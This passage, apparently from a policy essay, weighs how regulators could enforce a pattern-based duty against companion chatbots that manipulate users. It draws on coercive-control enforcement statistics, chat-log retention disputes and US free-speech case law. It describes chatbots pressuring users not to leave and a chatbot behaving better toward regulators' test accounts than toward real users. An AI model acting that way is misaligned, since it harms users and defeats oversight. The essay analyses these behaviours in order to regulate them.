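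A law requiring logs could give companies a reason to keep them, but the law itself would have to be proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court objected, among other things, that the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime. Judges might be more lenient about records that protect the users themselves, but the full text of users' conversations reveals far more than a list of calls.

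### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

An American copyright case gives some idea of what compulsory retention involves. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 over the use of its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise delete. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and outputs for paying API customers, which OpenAI had been keeping for 30 days. Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

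OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad, rested on speculation and forced it to break its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. It asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not affect businesses on its Enterprise plan, schools and universities on its Edu plan, or customers whose contracts provide for no data retention. If a companion app's company rents its model under such a contract, the model's developer keeps no conversations, so the only logs are those kept by the app's company.

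The two sides ended the dispute by agreement. From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to preserve newly deleted chats, but it had to keep what it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to preserve outputs from certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI said it would keep storing some data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. A chat that someone in Ohio deleted that June might therefore still be on OpenAI's servers, long after the promised 30 days.

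The newspapers also asked to read 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the courts relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the material. Stein added that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

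The courts' refusal to accept a filtered sample would help a chatbot regulator. If a company picks out the relevant chats, outsiders can't check what it missed. The regulator also needs the innocent conversations to work out how often the chatbot pressures users to stay. If it did so in thirty-one replies, for example, the regulator needs to know that users said goodbye forty times.

But a sample of this kind would not reveal what happened to Nadia. Suppose an auditor drew 20 million conversations at random from 20 billion. The chance of drawing even two of her forty evenings would be less than one in 1,000. And if removing her details also removed her account code, nobody could tell that the two conversations came from the same person. Auditors who want to find single-user patterns should therefore select accounts at random and read each one's full history.

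The parties still dispute whether OpenAI's records are complete. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case, in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The court is not known to have ruled on the request.

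### Character.AI's stored conversations

Character.AI stores every exchange between its users and its characters, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). After the company went into bankruptcy in 2026, that archive became an asset it could sell.

In October, 40 attorneys general asked for protection of users' conversations in any sale during Character.AI's bankruptcy. They also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on children (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company's 48-page draft contract contained none of the nine conditions they set (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an independent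 ombudsman to advise it on users' privacy (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

In November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general filed a formal objection to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some chats were sexual, and in others users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm or eating disorders. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score if the company had flagged the user. The proposed terms would have let the buyer ignore deletion requests and resell the data.

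Character.AI's users had reason to expect privacy. The company's privacy policy read, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When consumer groups tested one of its therapist characters, it told them that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

On 2 December, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform, with an offer of over $32 million. The bidder was less than three weeks old. Its backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that the company is selling user data to a data buyer. The new owner will receive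 the chats so that users can keep their characters and histories, but it will not receive the accounts of under-18s. The court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

The company has a point about continuity, since someone who has talked to the same character for two years may be glad that the new owner has their chat history. But it could have asked each user before transferring it. Excluding minors improves on the earlier terms, though it may miss children who lied about their age, which the French law clinic's testers found they could do on Character.AI. Someone must also preserve the excluded records for any child who later needs them in court.

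A pattern-based duty would create more data of this kind. Its safety flags would produce a list of people flagged as suicidal, dependent or easily manipulated, and a fraudster would pay for that list. The law should therefore require companies to store the evidence separately, forbid them to use it for advertising or training, and bind any buyer to the same limits. The ban on training addresses a complaint that regulators already make. Kentucky accuses Character.AI of "retroactively repurposing user data" to refine its model, according to FKKS's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*.

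### Five ways to keep the evidence

| Option | Can it prove a single-user pattern? | Can it prove a product-wide pattern? | Main privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Yes | Yes | Everyone's conversations stay exposed to leaks, lawsuits and sales |
| Delete after 90 days, with a hold after a complaint or warning | Yes, if the hold comes in time | Yes | Recent conversations and held histories stay exposed |
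| Copies held by users | Yes, if the user kept one | Only if many users share theirs | Other people may get into the user's phone |
| Random samples for auditors | Only for the accounts selected | Yes | Strangers read private conversations |
| Aggregate analysis | No | Yes | Low, if it leaves out very small groups |

The length of a rolling window matters because a pattern takes time to form. If the company behind Nadia's app deleted each record after 30 days, the records from the first 12 days would be gone by the end of her six weeks. With a 90-day window, she would have another 48 days to complain before the first message disappeared.

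Many people would never complain because they wouldn't notice the manipulation, so a warning from the company's own software should also trigger a hold. Most of these warnings may be false, but in the earlier example the company would hold only 14,450 histories out of a million. This would intrude heavily on the people wrongly flagged, but keeping everyone's history would be a much greater intrusion.

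Nadia could instead keep the only full copy on her phone. The company might object that she had edited it, but it could detect edits by storing a hash of each conversation, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Nobody can read the conversation from a well-designed hash, but anyone with Nadia's copy can check that it matches. But people lose phones, and a controlling partner may search them. For someone living with such a partner, a record on a distant server may be safer than one on her phone.

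Auditors don't need many conversations to detect a product-wide pattern. With a random sample of 400 messages in which users say goodbye, they could estimate the share of replies that pressure the user to stay to within about five percentage points. But users may resent strangers reading their private messages. In a proposed class action described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about outside companies' reviews of conversations. A deployer should tell users about audits in advance. Asking each user for permission would be fairer, but those who agreed might not be typical of all users.

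Aggregate analysis avoids most of this because software reads the conversations and people see only totals. Sharma and colleagues worked under privacy rules of this kind, but could not follow users from one conversation to the next. A company could have its software count the days with listed conduct on each account, then publish only the number of accounts with more than ten such days. A regulator would then know whether a few users received most of the manipulative messages, without learning who they were. But it would have to trust the software's labels unless auditors checked some of them against the conversations.

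The best arrangement is probably for the company to publish aggregate counts, let auditors check a small sample of accounts, and delete conversations after 90 days unless a hold applies. Users could download their own copies. Keeping everything would help catch more patterns that appear in only one user's conversations, especially those that people recognise only a year later, but it would put every user at risk to catch what is probably a small number of cases.

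### Deleted chats and models run at home

The 90-day minimum should bind the company, but users should be able to delete their conversations sooner. If Nadia deletes an evening's conversation because it embarrasses her, the company should erase the text within 30 days, even though it may be her best evidence. The app could warn her of that and offer her a copy first. If she has already complained, it should ask whether she wants to keep the conversation for her case.

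Deletions can distort the record in either direction. Wang's worry about deleted chats applies here too, because users may delete the conversations in which a chatbot treated them worst. Or Nadia might delete the conversations in which Theo urged her to see Priya, and the company would lose its defence. The company could keep only the date of each deleted conversation, so that a reviewer would at least know about the gaps.

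Some people avoid companies' servers by running a model on their own computer. A company selling an app that runs the model on a phone is still a deployer, because it chooses the character's instructions and the notifications. It can test each version before release and keep a copy. The app could store a 90-day record on the phone for the user to export, and only that record could prove a pattern of conduct toward a single user. A regulator could look for a pattern across the whole product by buying the app and checking how it responds to a few hundred goodbyes.

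There may be no deployer if someone downloads a free model, writes the character's instructions and talks to it at home. Lawmakers could require all such software to send its logs to a regulator, but that would take away the privacy that leads some people to run models locally. A user with the source code could also remove the logging.

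## Which enforcement failures would carry over?

Most stalking and coercive-control cases end long before they reach court. Two of the main causes, lack of evidence and victims withdrawing, would probably matter less with chatbots, because the company has a record of every message and a regulator can act without any particular user's cooperation. But users would probably report manipulation even less often than victims report abuse, and regulators could easily repeat the police's mistake of reacting only to the most visible incident. Chatbots would also create new problems, because a company can change a chatbot's personality overnight with a software update.

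No regulator is known to have enforced a pattern-based duty against a chatbot company, so the table gives judgments rather than findings.

| Failure | With chatbots | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence of what happened | Shrinks | Every message leaves a record, though the company holds it |
| Victims who never report | Grows | Most users don't notice manipulation |
| Officials who see incidents instead of a pattern | Recurs | One shocking message is easier to judge than six weeks of mild ones |
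| Victims who withdraw | Shrinks | A regulator can proceed without any one user |
| Action only after violence | Recurs | Deaths attract lawsuits and attention |
| Short time limits | Recurs in a new form | Companies may delete the evidence first |
| Uneven local practice | Recurs in a new form | Regulators may watch the famous companies and miss the small ones |
| Updates, scale, insolvency, companies abroad | New | The defendant is a product that a company can change, sell or move |

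### Most cases end without a charge

Police in England and Wales recorded 4,246 offences of controlling or coercive behaviour in 2016/17 and 24,856 in 2019/20. The share that led to a charge fell from 11% in 2017/18 to 6% in 2018/19, according to the Home Office review of the offence. About 85% of 2018/19 cases ended in "evidential difficulties", a category that includes cases where the victim stopped supporting the investigation.

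The falling charge rate does not prove that police were getting worse at handling these cases. The charge rate for all crimes with a victim fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). From 2018/19, police also had to record both offences if a man controlled his partner and hit her, whereas before they usually recorded just one. If prosecutors then charged only the assault, the statistics gained a coercive-control offence without a charge.

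Charges that reached a first hearing have since risen from 198 in 2016 to 4,955 in 2024, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*. The next table compares these charges with the offences police recorded, using later police figures from Women's Aid's *Criminalisation of coercive control reaches six-year anniversary* and Resolution's *Evolution of a concept*.

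| Police year | Offences recorded | Charges (calendar year) | Charges per 100 offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 4,246 | 198 (2016) | 5 |
| 2017/18 | 9,053 | 798 (2017) | 9 |
| 2018/19 | 17,616 | 1,165 (2018) | 7 |
| 2019/20 | 24,856 | 1,170 (2019) | 5 |
| 2020/21 | 33,954 | 1,347 (2020) | 4 |
| 2022/23 | 43,774 | 2,424 (2022) | 6 |
| 2023/24 | 45,310 | 3,729 (2023) | 8 |

The comparison is rough, because police years start in April and a charge may come long after police record the offence. But it suggests that charges fell behind recorded offences until about 2020 and then began to catch up. Police recorded 56,123 offences in the year to March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics, and prosecutors brought 3,149 charges in the first half of 2025. At that pace, there would be about 11 charges for every 100 offences. However, the law firm Woolley & Co found a marked fall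 in charge rates in 2024/25, according to Brighton Journal's *10 years of coercive control law*. The firm used police records of how cases ended, which can change as investigations finish, so it is unclear whether the recovery has stalled.

The reasons police close cases are more useful for predicting what would happen with chatbots. In 2018/19, police closed 51% of coercive-control cases because the victim did not support action, slightly below the 54% for domestic abuse as a whole. They closed another 35% because they could not gather enough evidence even though the victim was willing, compared with 24% for all domestic abuse. Coercive control therefore stands out for how hard it is to prove.

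Newer laws have produced very few cases. In the first year after New South Wales made coercive control a crime in July 2024, police recorded 297 incidents, according to the NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research's *Coercive Control Monitoring Report June 2025* (2025). Each incident was a course of conduct, and the average incident involved four kinds of controlling behaviour. Police laid nine charges. Prosecutors withdrew two, and one defendant pleaded guilty.

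The NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research's *Coercive Control Monitoring Report* (2026) lists a total of 473 incidents and 22 charges by the end of 2025. There was still only one conviction, prosecutors had withdrawn four charges, and 17 were awaiting court. Ireland made stalking a separate offence in November 2023, and three years later courts had convicted six people of it (Burne, *Gardaí took more than a year to add stalking*, 2026).

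A campaigner quoted in SBS's *Why landmark coercive control laws have only led to a handful of charges* blamed the low number of charges in New South Wales on an "incredibly high" legal threshold. Prosecutors there must prove intent but not harm, while English prosecutors must prove a serious effect but not intent. In its first full year, the English offence led to 22 times as many charges as the New South Wales one, in a population about seven times as large. The comparison isn't exact because the English offence also covers relatives, but it suggests that removing the need to prove harm achieves little if prosecutors must still prove intent.

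Scotland would be a better test, because its prosecutors can rely on recklessness and do not have to prove actual harm. Police there recorded 39,711 crimes linked to domestic abuse in 2024/25 (Caithness Business, *Domestic abuse recorded by the police in Scotland, 2024-25*, 2026). Common assault made up 37% of them. The pattern offence was not among the three most common types, so it accounted for 14% at most. Most recorded domestic abuse there still consists of other crimes, even though the pattern offence is easier to prove on paper.

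Those figures count recorded crimes, not convictions, so they cannot show whether dropping proof of harm helps in court. Scotland's offence has never required proof of harm, so there is no earlier period to compare. Scots law has also traditionally required evidence from two independent sources, which could offset some of the benefit. A regulator could therefore use the Scottish offence as a model for drafting the harm test, but would have no good evidence from Scotland of how many more cases would succeed.

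### Better records, held by the defendant

Chatbot cases would largely avoid the problem that set coercive control apart in 2018/19, which the Home Office attributes to the difficulty of proving older incidents and abuse that left no physical trace. A chatbot's conduct consists of messages, so Nadia would not have to remember what her companion chatbot wrote. The draft duty also requires only likely harm, so nobody would need to collect evidence of a serious effect.

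Domestic stalking cases suggest that records could make a real difference to charging rates. Police brought charges in 17% of these cases in 2018/19, nearly three times the rate for coercive control, although both offences require a pattern. One likely reason is that stalkers leave messages and call records. Another is that many victims have already left the stalker. Only 40% of the stalking cases were closed because the victim did not support action. Chatbot cases would also have records, but many users would still be attached to the product.

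With good transcripts, the parties would agree that Theo asked Nadia for ten more minutes but disagree about whether that was manipulation or affection. Police officers who cannot prove that an incident happened never reach this question, but a regulator would reach it in every case. Cases that now fail for lack of evidence might still fail because people disagree about what the evidence means.

The company would also hold most of the evidence. A stalking victim has the messages on her own phone, and the police can search the suspect's. Nadia has at most her conversations, and not the instructions behind them or the experiments that produced them. A company can delay by objecting that the records contain trade secrets or other people's private messages. The New York Times and OpenAI were still fighting over chat logs more than two years after their lawsuit began. A regulator would need the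 power to demand records by a fixed date, and to presume that any records the company failed to keep would have counted against it.

Regulators can collect some evidence without the company's help by opening test accounts, as De Freitas and colleagues did for their study of how chatbots respond to goodbyes. But a company might recognise the test accounts and make its chatbot behave better towards them. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A regulator could catch this by comparing its test results with the company's logs of real users. If the chatbot pressures 5% of test users to stay but 40% of real ones, the company should have to explain the difference.

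### Patterns that nobody recognises

The police learn of only a small part of coercive control. A trial survey suggested that at least 572,000 adults in England and Wales experienced it in 2017/18, when police recorded 9,053 offences. That estimate is uncertain, and the Office for National Statistics says that even its newer survey questions can't measure the offence. But the gap is too wide for survey error to explain. Only 17.3% of people who experienced any kind of domestic abuse that year reported it to the police.

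Many victims don't recognise the pattern. The Crown Prosecution Service describes two women abused by the same man. One said she "didn't know this could be a crime", and went to the police only after a violent argument. The other thought she was being "overly dramatic" until she saw the list of charges against him. Both said he was kind and supportive at first, so they mistook his early attempts at control for concern.

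Police officers have missed patterns too. The Conversation's *Coercive control cases have doubled* describes research that found police charged 16% of coercive-control cases over 18 months, but 32% of domestic assaults that caused actual bodily harm. An officer who sees a bruise focuses on what happened that evening, but has to ask about the previous year to find a pattern.

Poor computer systems made this worse. After the stalking charities' formal complaint in 2022, three police oversight and standards bodies investigated and made 29 recommendations. One was to make stalking searchable in police records even when officers had entered another offence as the main crime. Otherwise, if a man broke his former girlfriend's window after months of following her, a later search for stalking might not find the case. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *NPCC report on the progress made by police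 forces* (2025) found that one of the most common record systems still lacked this function. Some forces had officers type the extra offence into a free-text summary instead. In Ireland, police took over a year to add stalking to their system.

Training was also patchy. By January 2025, police in England and Wales had completed online stalking courses 88,879 times, about nine times as many as in 2023. There were nearly 149,000 officers, though not all needed the training. Some officers whom forces had named as stalking contacts had no specialist training. There was also no accredited tool for assessing risk in all kinds of stalking.

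Chatbot users would probably recognise even less. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, most people flagged none of the manipulative turns. Users who did complain might take each problem to a different body. Nadia could tell the app store that Theo is clingy, the data protection regulator that his notifications keep coming, and the consumer regulator that she had trouble cancelling. Each would record a minor complaint about a different problem, and none would see a pattern.

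But a regulator can combine complaints about a chatbot because they concern the same product. Suppose 5,000 of an app's million users experience a real pattern, one in five of them notices it, and one in six of those complains. The regulator receives about 170 complaints. If 5,000 women each had a different abuser, 170 complaints would leave the police unaware of more than 4,800 men. But 170 similar complaints about one app would be more than enough to start an investigation, and a single order could protect all 5,000 users.

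To benefit from this, agencies would have to share complaints and sort them by product, with a field for repeated conduct from the day the law took effect. Sharing complaints would not help a man whose chatbot has agreed for weeks that his neighbours are poisoning him, because no other complaint would look like his. Only the company's own monitoring or someone who knows him is likely to find such a case.

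### Users who defend the product

In 2024 Claire Waxman, London's Victims' Commissioner, reviewed how the Metropolitan Police handled stalking. According to the Victims' Commissioner's *Statement*, 45% of victims withdrew and police took no further action for another 41%, so at most 14% had cases that went further. The review also found "confusion" about stalking law among police and others in the justice system.

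Some victims withdraw even after a charge. They may rely on the defendant's income, have children with him or want to stay with him. In the year to March 2026, 16,416 domestic-abuse prosecutions in England and Wales ended without a conviction. In 7,599 of them (46%), this was because the victim retracted, did not attend the trial or gave evidence that didn't support the case, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026). Prosecutors can continue without the victim if they have enough other evidence, but the Home Office notes that a case without physical evidence may depend on the victim's account.

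A chatbot regulator would depend much less on any one person. If Nadia lost interest in her complaint, the regulator could still test how the app handles goodbyes and examine totals from its logs. But in a case about her alone, her conversations would be the evidence, and the regulator would struggle to justify reading three thousand of an adult's private messages to protect her from something she says she enjoys.

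Many users might not only withdraw but also see the regulator as the threat, because people can like problematic replies and grow attached to a warm chatbot, as the studies of Claude.ai users and British adults found. A woman who reports an abusive partner may fear what he will do to her, whereas Nadia might fear that the company would change Theo so much that she no longer recognised him.

A regulator should treat users' defence of an app as evidence, since users know things about their lives that no transcript contains. But the manipulation may have shaped their opinion. One way to find out is to let a random group of users try the app for a month without the clinging replies and then choose which version to keep. If most wanted the old replies back, the regulator should hesitate to ban them. If most preferred the new version, or hadn't noticed any change, their earlier enthusiasm would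 be much weaker evidence.

A company could also organise its users politically. If a million people trust its app, it can tell them all that officials want to take their companions away, and it could have the companions deliver the message. A telephone company accused of making silent calls has no such supporters. Police forces are criticised for failing victims of abuse, but hardly anyone lobbies them on behalf of stalkers. The existing enforcement failure would get worse, because a regulator might drop a good case to avoid angering the people it was meant to protect.

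### Waiting for a death

The offence of coercive control was meant to apply even without violence, but prosecutors mostly charge it alongside other offences. In 2019, prosecutors in England and Wales took 1,112 defendants to court for it, and for 528 of them another offence was the main one. The Home Office suggests that police may notice control only when they are already investigating an assault, or that prosecutors may add other charges because the maximum sentence for coercive control is only five years.

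The contrast is even clearer in New South Wales, where police recorded coercive control as the only offence in 193 events, about 41% of the total, but it was the only charge in just two. In another 20, it was charged alongside other offences, most often stalking or intimidation, and assault. In 186 events, police had recorded coercive control but the suspect faced only other charges. Prosecutors may have good reasons for choosing the charge that is easier to prove, and a man jailed for assault is no longer controlling his partner's daily life. But if they almost never charge coercive control by itself, the offence offers little to a woman whose partner has never hit her.

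With chatbots, a death could draw attention in the way that an assault does in these cases. The best-known American lawsuits followed suicides, a murder-suicide and school or university shootings, although Florida's complaint also describes survivors such as Allan Brooks. A death gives lawyers a named victim and a harm that nobody can call trivial, while six weeks of cancelled plans with a friend gives them neither. A regulator with a small staff and worried ministers would also be drawn to the worst cases.

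A regulator would be right to deal with those cases first, but if it dealt with nothing else, companies would perfect their replies about suicide and leave the rest of the product alone. Adam Raine's parents allege months of isolating conversation before his death, and a regulator that waited for the death would have been too late to help him. Coercive-control laws were meant to end that kind of delay.

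Regular testing would make regulators less dependent on tragedies. If a regulator sent 200 goodbyes to each of the 20 most popular companion apps twice a year, it would collect 8,000 replies annually. De Freitas and colleagues had two people classify 1,200 by hand, so a small team could manage it. The regulator could then publish the results for each app, and open a case against the worst even if nobody had died.

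Regulators should also bring some cases about the pattern alone. If they always combine the pattern claim with claims about child safety or privacy, companies may settle and courts may never interpret the pattern rule. In New South Wales, no contested case had reached a verdict after the first year, so the head of the state's crime statistics bureau told the news agency AAP, "We're still in a state of unknown." Companies would have little reason to redesign a product for an untested rule.

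### Time limits and local differences

Prosecutors in England and Wales generally have six months from the last incident to bring the basic stalking charge. In reply to a December 2025 written question in Parliament about this limit, the minister said the Wright review of stalking law would consider the time limits. In New South Wales, the median time from a coercive-control event to a charge was 188 days, so at least half of those charges might have come too late under a six-month limit.

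A legislature could easily give a chatbot regulator more time, but the deletion of records could still limit how long it has in practice. If companies delete conversations after 90 days, many could be gone before a long investigation was half finished. The hold on records should therefore start as soon as someone makes a credible complaint, before the regulator decides whether the complaint is right. Deletion is a smaller problem for a product-wide pattern, because the company would keep its old settings for years and a tester could replay them.

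Neither England nor New South Wales applied its offence to earlier behaviour, so the first investigators could not use the history of long relationships. SBS mentions this as a reason for the low number of charges. This limit would matter much less for conversational AI products, because a pattern of ten days in six weeks can form within two months of a law taking effect.

Recorded offence rates and charge rates also vary widely between police forces. In 2019/20, police in Lincolnshire recorded 197 coercive-control offences per 100,000 people, while the Metropolitan Police in London recorded 16. Lincolnshire recorded more offences in total, despite its much smaller population. The Home Office doesn't know how far this reflects real differences in abuse, willingness to report it or recording practices. Swansea Bay News' *Local forces top the table* reports that in one year the charge rate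 rose from 4.05% to 8.65% in Dyfed-Powys and fell to zero in the City of London, though the City force is small and may handle only a few cases.

A national regulator would remove most of these differences within one country, but they would reappear between countries and between American states, where Florida might investigate an app that a neighbouring state ignores. They would also appear between companies. Regulators know ChatGPT and Character.AI from the news, but De Freitas and colleagues found the most manipulative goodbyes on PolyBuzz and Talkie. A fair testing programme would choose apps by the number of users or the time they spend, rather than by press coverage.

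### A product that keeps changing

The company behind Nadia's app could change its model twice in six weeks, whereas a man who stalks someone for that long is the same person throughout. If one version produced 14 of the clinging goodbyes and the next produced 17, the company might argue that there were two short patterns instead of one, or that the version at fault no longer exists. The draft duty largely avoids this problem because it holds the deployer responsible and counts what happened to the user, whichever model produced it.

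Orders are a bigger problem. If a regulator spends six months proving that one version of a chatbot pressures users to stay, the company may have replaced that version by then, and an order to change it would achieve nothing. An order should therefore set a limit, such as pressuring users in no more than 2% of goodbyes, and require a new test after every major update. Otherwise a company could fix the chatbot's replies for an inspection, and a new model could learn the old ones again a month later without anybody intending it.

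Updates can also fix a problem faster than a court could. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it. A company that finds, repairs and reports a fault should face a smaller penalty, or none, so that it has a reason to look for faults. But it should have to preserve the old version, since users harmed by that version may still have claims.

### Too many cases for any police force

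The number of possible cases would overwhelm methods designed for individual suspects. In the earlier worked example, software flagged 14,450 histories among one app's million users. Four apps of that size would produce more flags than the 56,123 coercive-control offences that police in England and Wales recorded in a year. Even with fewer flags, no regulator could open a file for each flagged user, interview them and send the case to a lawyer.

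Companies would have to do the first review, while the regulator checked a sample of their decisions. An old weakness would carry over, because a company reviewing its own conduct will tend to see isolated incidents rather than a pattern. Suppose its staff dismiss 14,000 of the 14,450 alarms, and the regulator rereads 300 of the dismissed histories, chosen at random. If the regulator disagrees with 60 of those dismissals, the company has probably missed about 2,800 patterns among the 14,000.

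Scale also makes each successful case much more valuable. An arrest may protect one woman, while a change to a chatbot's instructions can protect a million people by the next morning. Mistakes also do more harm at this scale. A regulator that wrongly orders a chatbot to stop asking users about their day makes the product worse for everyone at once. The regulator should therefore test large changes on a random group of users first, which the police can't do with an arrest.

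### Companies that fail or operate abroad

A bankrupt company may have no money left to pay a fine, whereas a person who commits a crime cannot escape responsibility through bankruptcy. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that this can happen even to one of the best-known companion companies. Small developers could also close one company and open another under a new name, with the same rented model and the same clingy character. A penalty against the old company would fall only on its creditors.

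The duty should therefore follow the product. Anyone who bought the characters, instructions or user accounts would also take on existing orders and the obligation to preserve evidence. Regulators could ban directors who repeatedly moved the same product between companies. These rules would lower the price an honest buyer would pay, and might lead some buyers to let a failing app close. Its users would then suddenly lose their companions, so a regulator might sometimes do better to accept a buyer with a plan to fix the product than to insist on every penalty.

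Foreign companies raise a similar difficulty, because a regulator may have legal power over them but be unable to collect a fine. Italy's privacy authority could fine the American company behind Replika, which had a reason to respond because it wanted to keep Italian customers. A two-person developer that uses a false address has no such reason. Police also struggle with stalkers overseas, but most coercive partners live in the same country as their victims, so a chatbot regulator would face this problem much more often.

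App stores, payment companies and the developers that rent out models may be easier to reach. Each could stop serving an app that ignored a final order. This would work well against apps that people download from a major store and pay for by card, but badly against a free website that runs its own copy of an open model. A regulator could do little more than block such a site and warn its users, some of whom would get around the block because they were attached to the chatbot.

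## Would such a duty survive a free-speech challenge?

In the United States, the draft duty would probably survive only in part. Courts there would be most likely to accept rules against contact that a user has refused. They would be least likely to accept the rule against discouraging a user's friendships, because it lets a chatbot express one opinion but not the opposite one. The duty would have a better chance in Europe, where courts weigh a restriction on speech against the harm it prevents.

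In the United States, the difficulty is the First Amendment. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling reason and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. Most laws fail this test. The draft duty depends on what a chatbot writes and how that is likely to affect the reader, so a regulator would have to read Theo's messages to Nadia to decide whether they count.

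Fraud, defamation and threats of violence are among the few kinds of speech that get little or no protection, but manipulation is not. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court said that history determines which kinds qualify, and many courts have since treated the list as practically closed.

### A stalking case about threats

Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer in Colorado whom he had never met. She never answered and repeatedly blocked him, but he kept opening new accounts. According to the judgment on FindLaw, some messages were as ordinary as "Good morning sweetheart", others suggested that he was watching her, and a few told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted him under a stalking law that covers repeated communications that cause serious emotional distress and would cause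 it in a reasonable person.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court overturned the ruling that had upheld Counterman's conviction. Colorado had to show only that a reasonable person would find his messages threatening. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that prosecutors must also prove recklessness, meaning that Counterman consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his messages as threats of violence.

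Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that the Constitution does not protect real threats. But she worried that people unsure what counts as a threat might avoid saying things they have a right to say, which lawyers call a chilling effect. She still did not require proof that Counterman wanted to threaten the singer or was practically certain that he would. She reasoned, in a passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*, that a stricter test would protect people who had knowingly taken a serious risk of harming someone, while probably adding little protection for lawful speech.

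The draft duty uses the kind of reasonable-person test that the Court rejected. It carries no prison sentence, but it may still fail, because Kagan noted that defamation law's recklessness rule applies to civil cases too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, pointed out that governments may restrict misleading commercial speech without proving what the speaker knew. The mental element required in a chatbot law may therefore depend on whether the law targets commercial deception or emotional pressure.

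Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the Court should have treated the case as one about stalking. In a part of her opinion that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, she wrote that laws against repeated, unwanted, direct contact raise fewer free-speech concerns than laws against single threatening remarks. She considered recklessness "amply sufficient" for stalking cases and would not have ruled on threats in general.

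*The First Amendment Problem of Stalking*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the majority misunderstood the case. Before trial, the prosecutor had dropped a charge based on threats, and the jury convicted Counterman under a provision that does not mention them. The article finds three reasons in Sotomayor's opinion for treating stalking laws more leniently. These laws protect people's right to be left alone, they do not favour one kind of speech over another, and a court is less likely to misread repeated messages than a single remark. The article would still require proof of some wrongful state of mind, though not necessarily recklessness, and would exempt speech about public matters.

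Only the last of Sotomayor's reasons clearly supports the draft duty, because forty goodbyes are harder to misread than one. The others don't clearly support it, because Nadia didn't ask Theo to leave her alone and the draft disfavours some kinds of speech.

### When a company ignores its own data

If American courts required recklessness, a regulator would have to show that the company knew of the risk. A head of product who keeps a chatbot's clinging goodbyes despite knowing that they upset some users is probably reckless. But if the company's software reported the problem and nobody opened the report, the company may only have been careless. Lord Justice Jacob would not have allowed British Gas a "defence of incompetence", but a recklessness rule comes close to providing one. It could also give companies a reason not to test their products.

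A regulator could largely solve this problem by notifying the company first, as Ofcom does, and penalizing it only if the conduct continued. The company could then hardly claim that it was unaware of the risk. But a company that had avoided learning about the first pattern would pay no penalty for it.

Libel cases raise a similar question about what an AI company knows. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its AI tools, and in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). One issue is "actual malice", which in libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes Starbuck's "sensational" theory for proving it, which involves incriminating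 statements about Google that Google's own chatbot allegedly produced. Complaints and test results would be much better evidence of what Google knew, because a system that invents facts about Starbuck could also invent facts about Google.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

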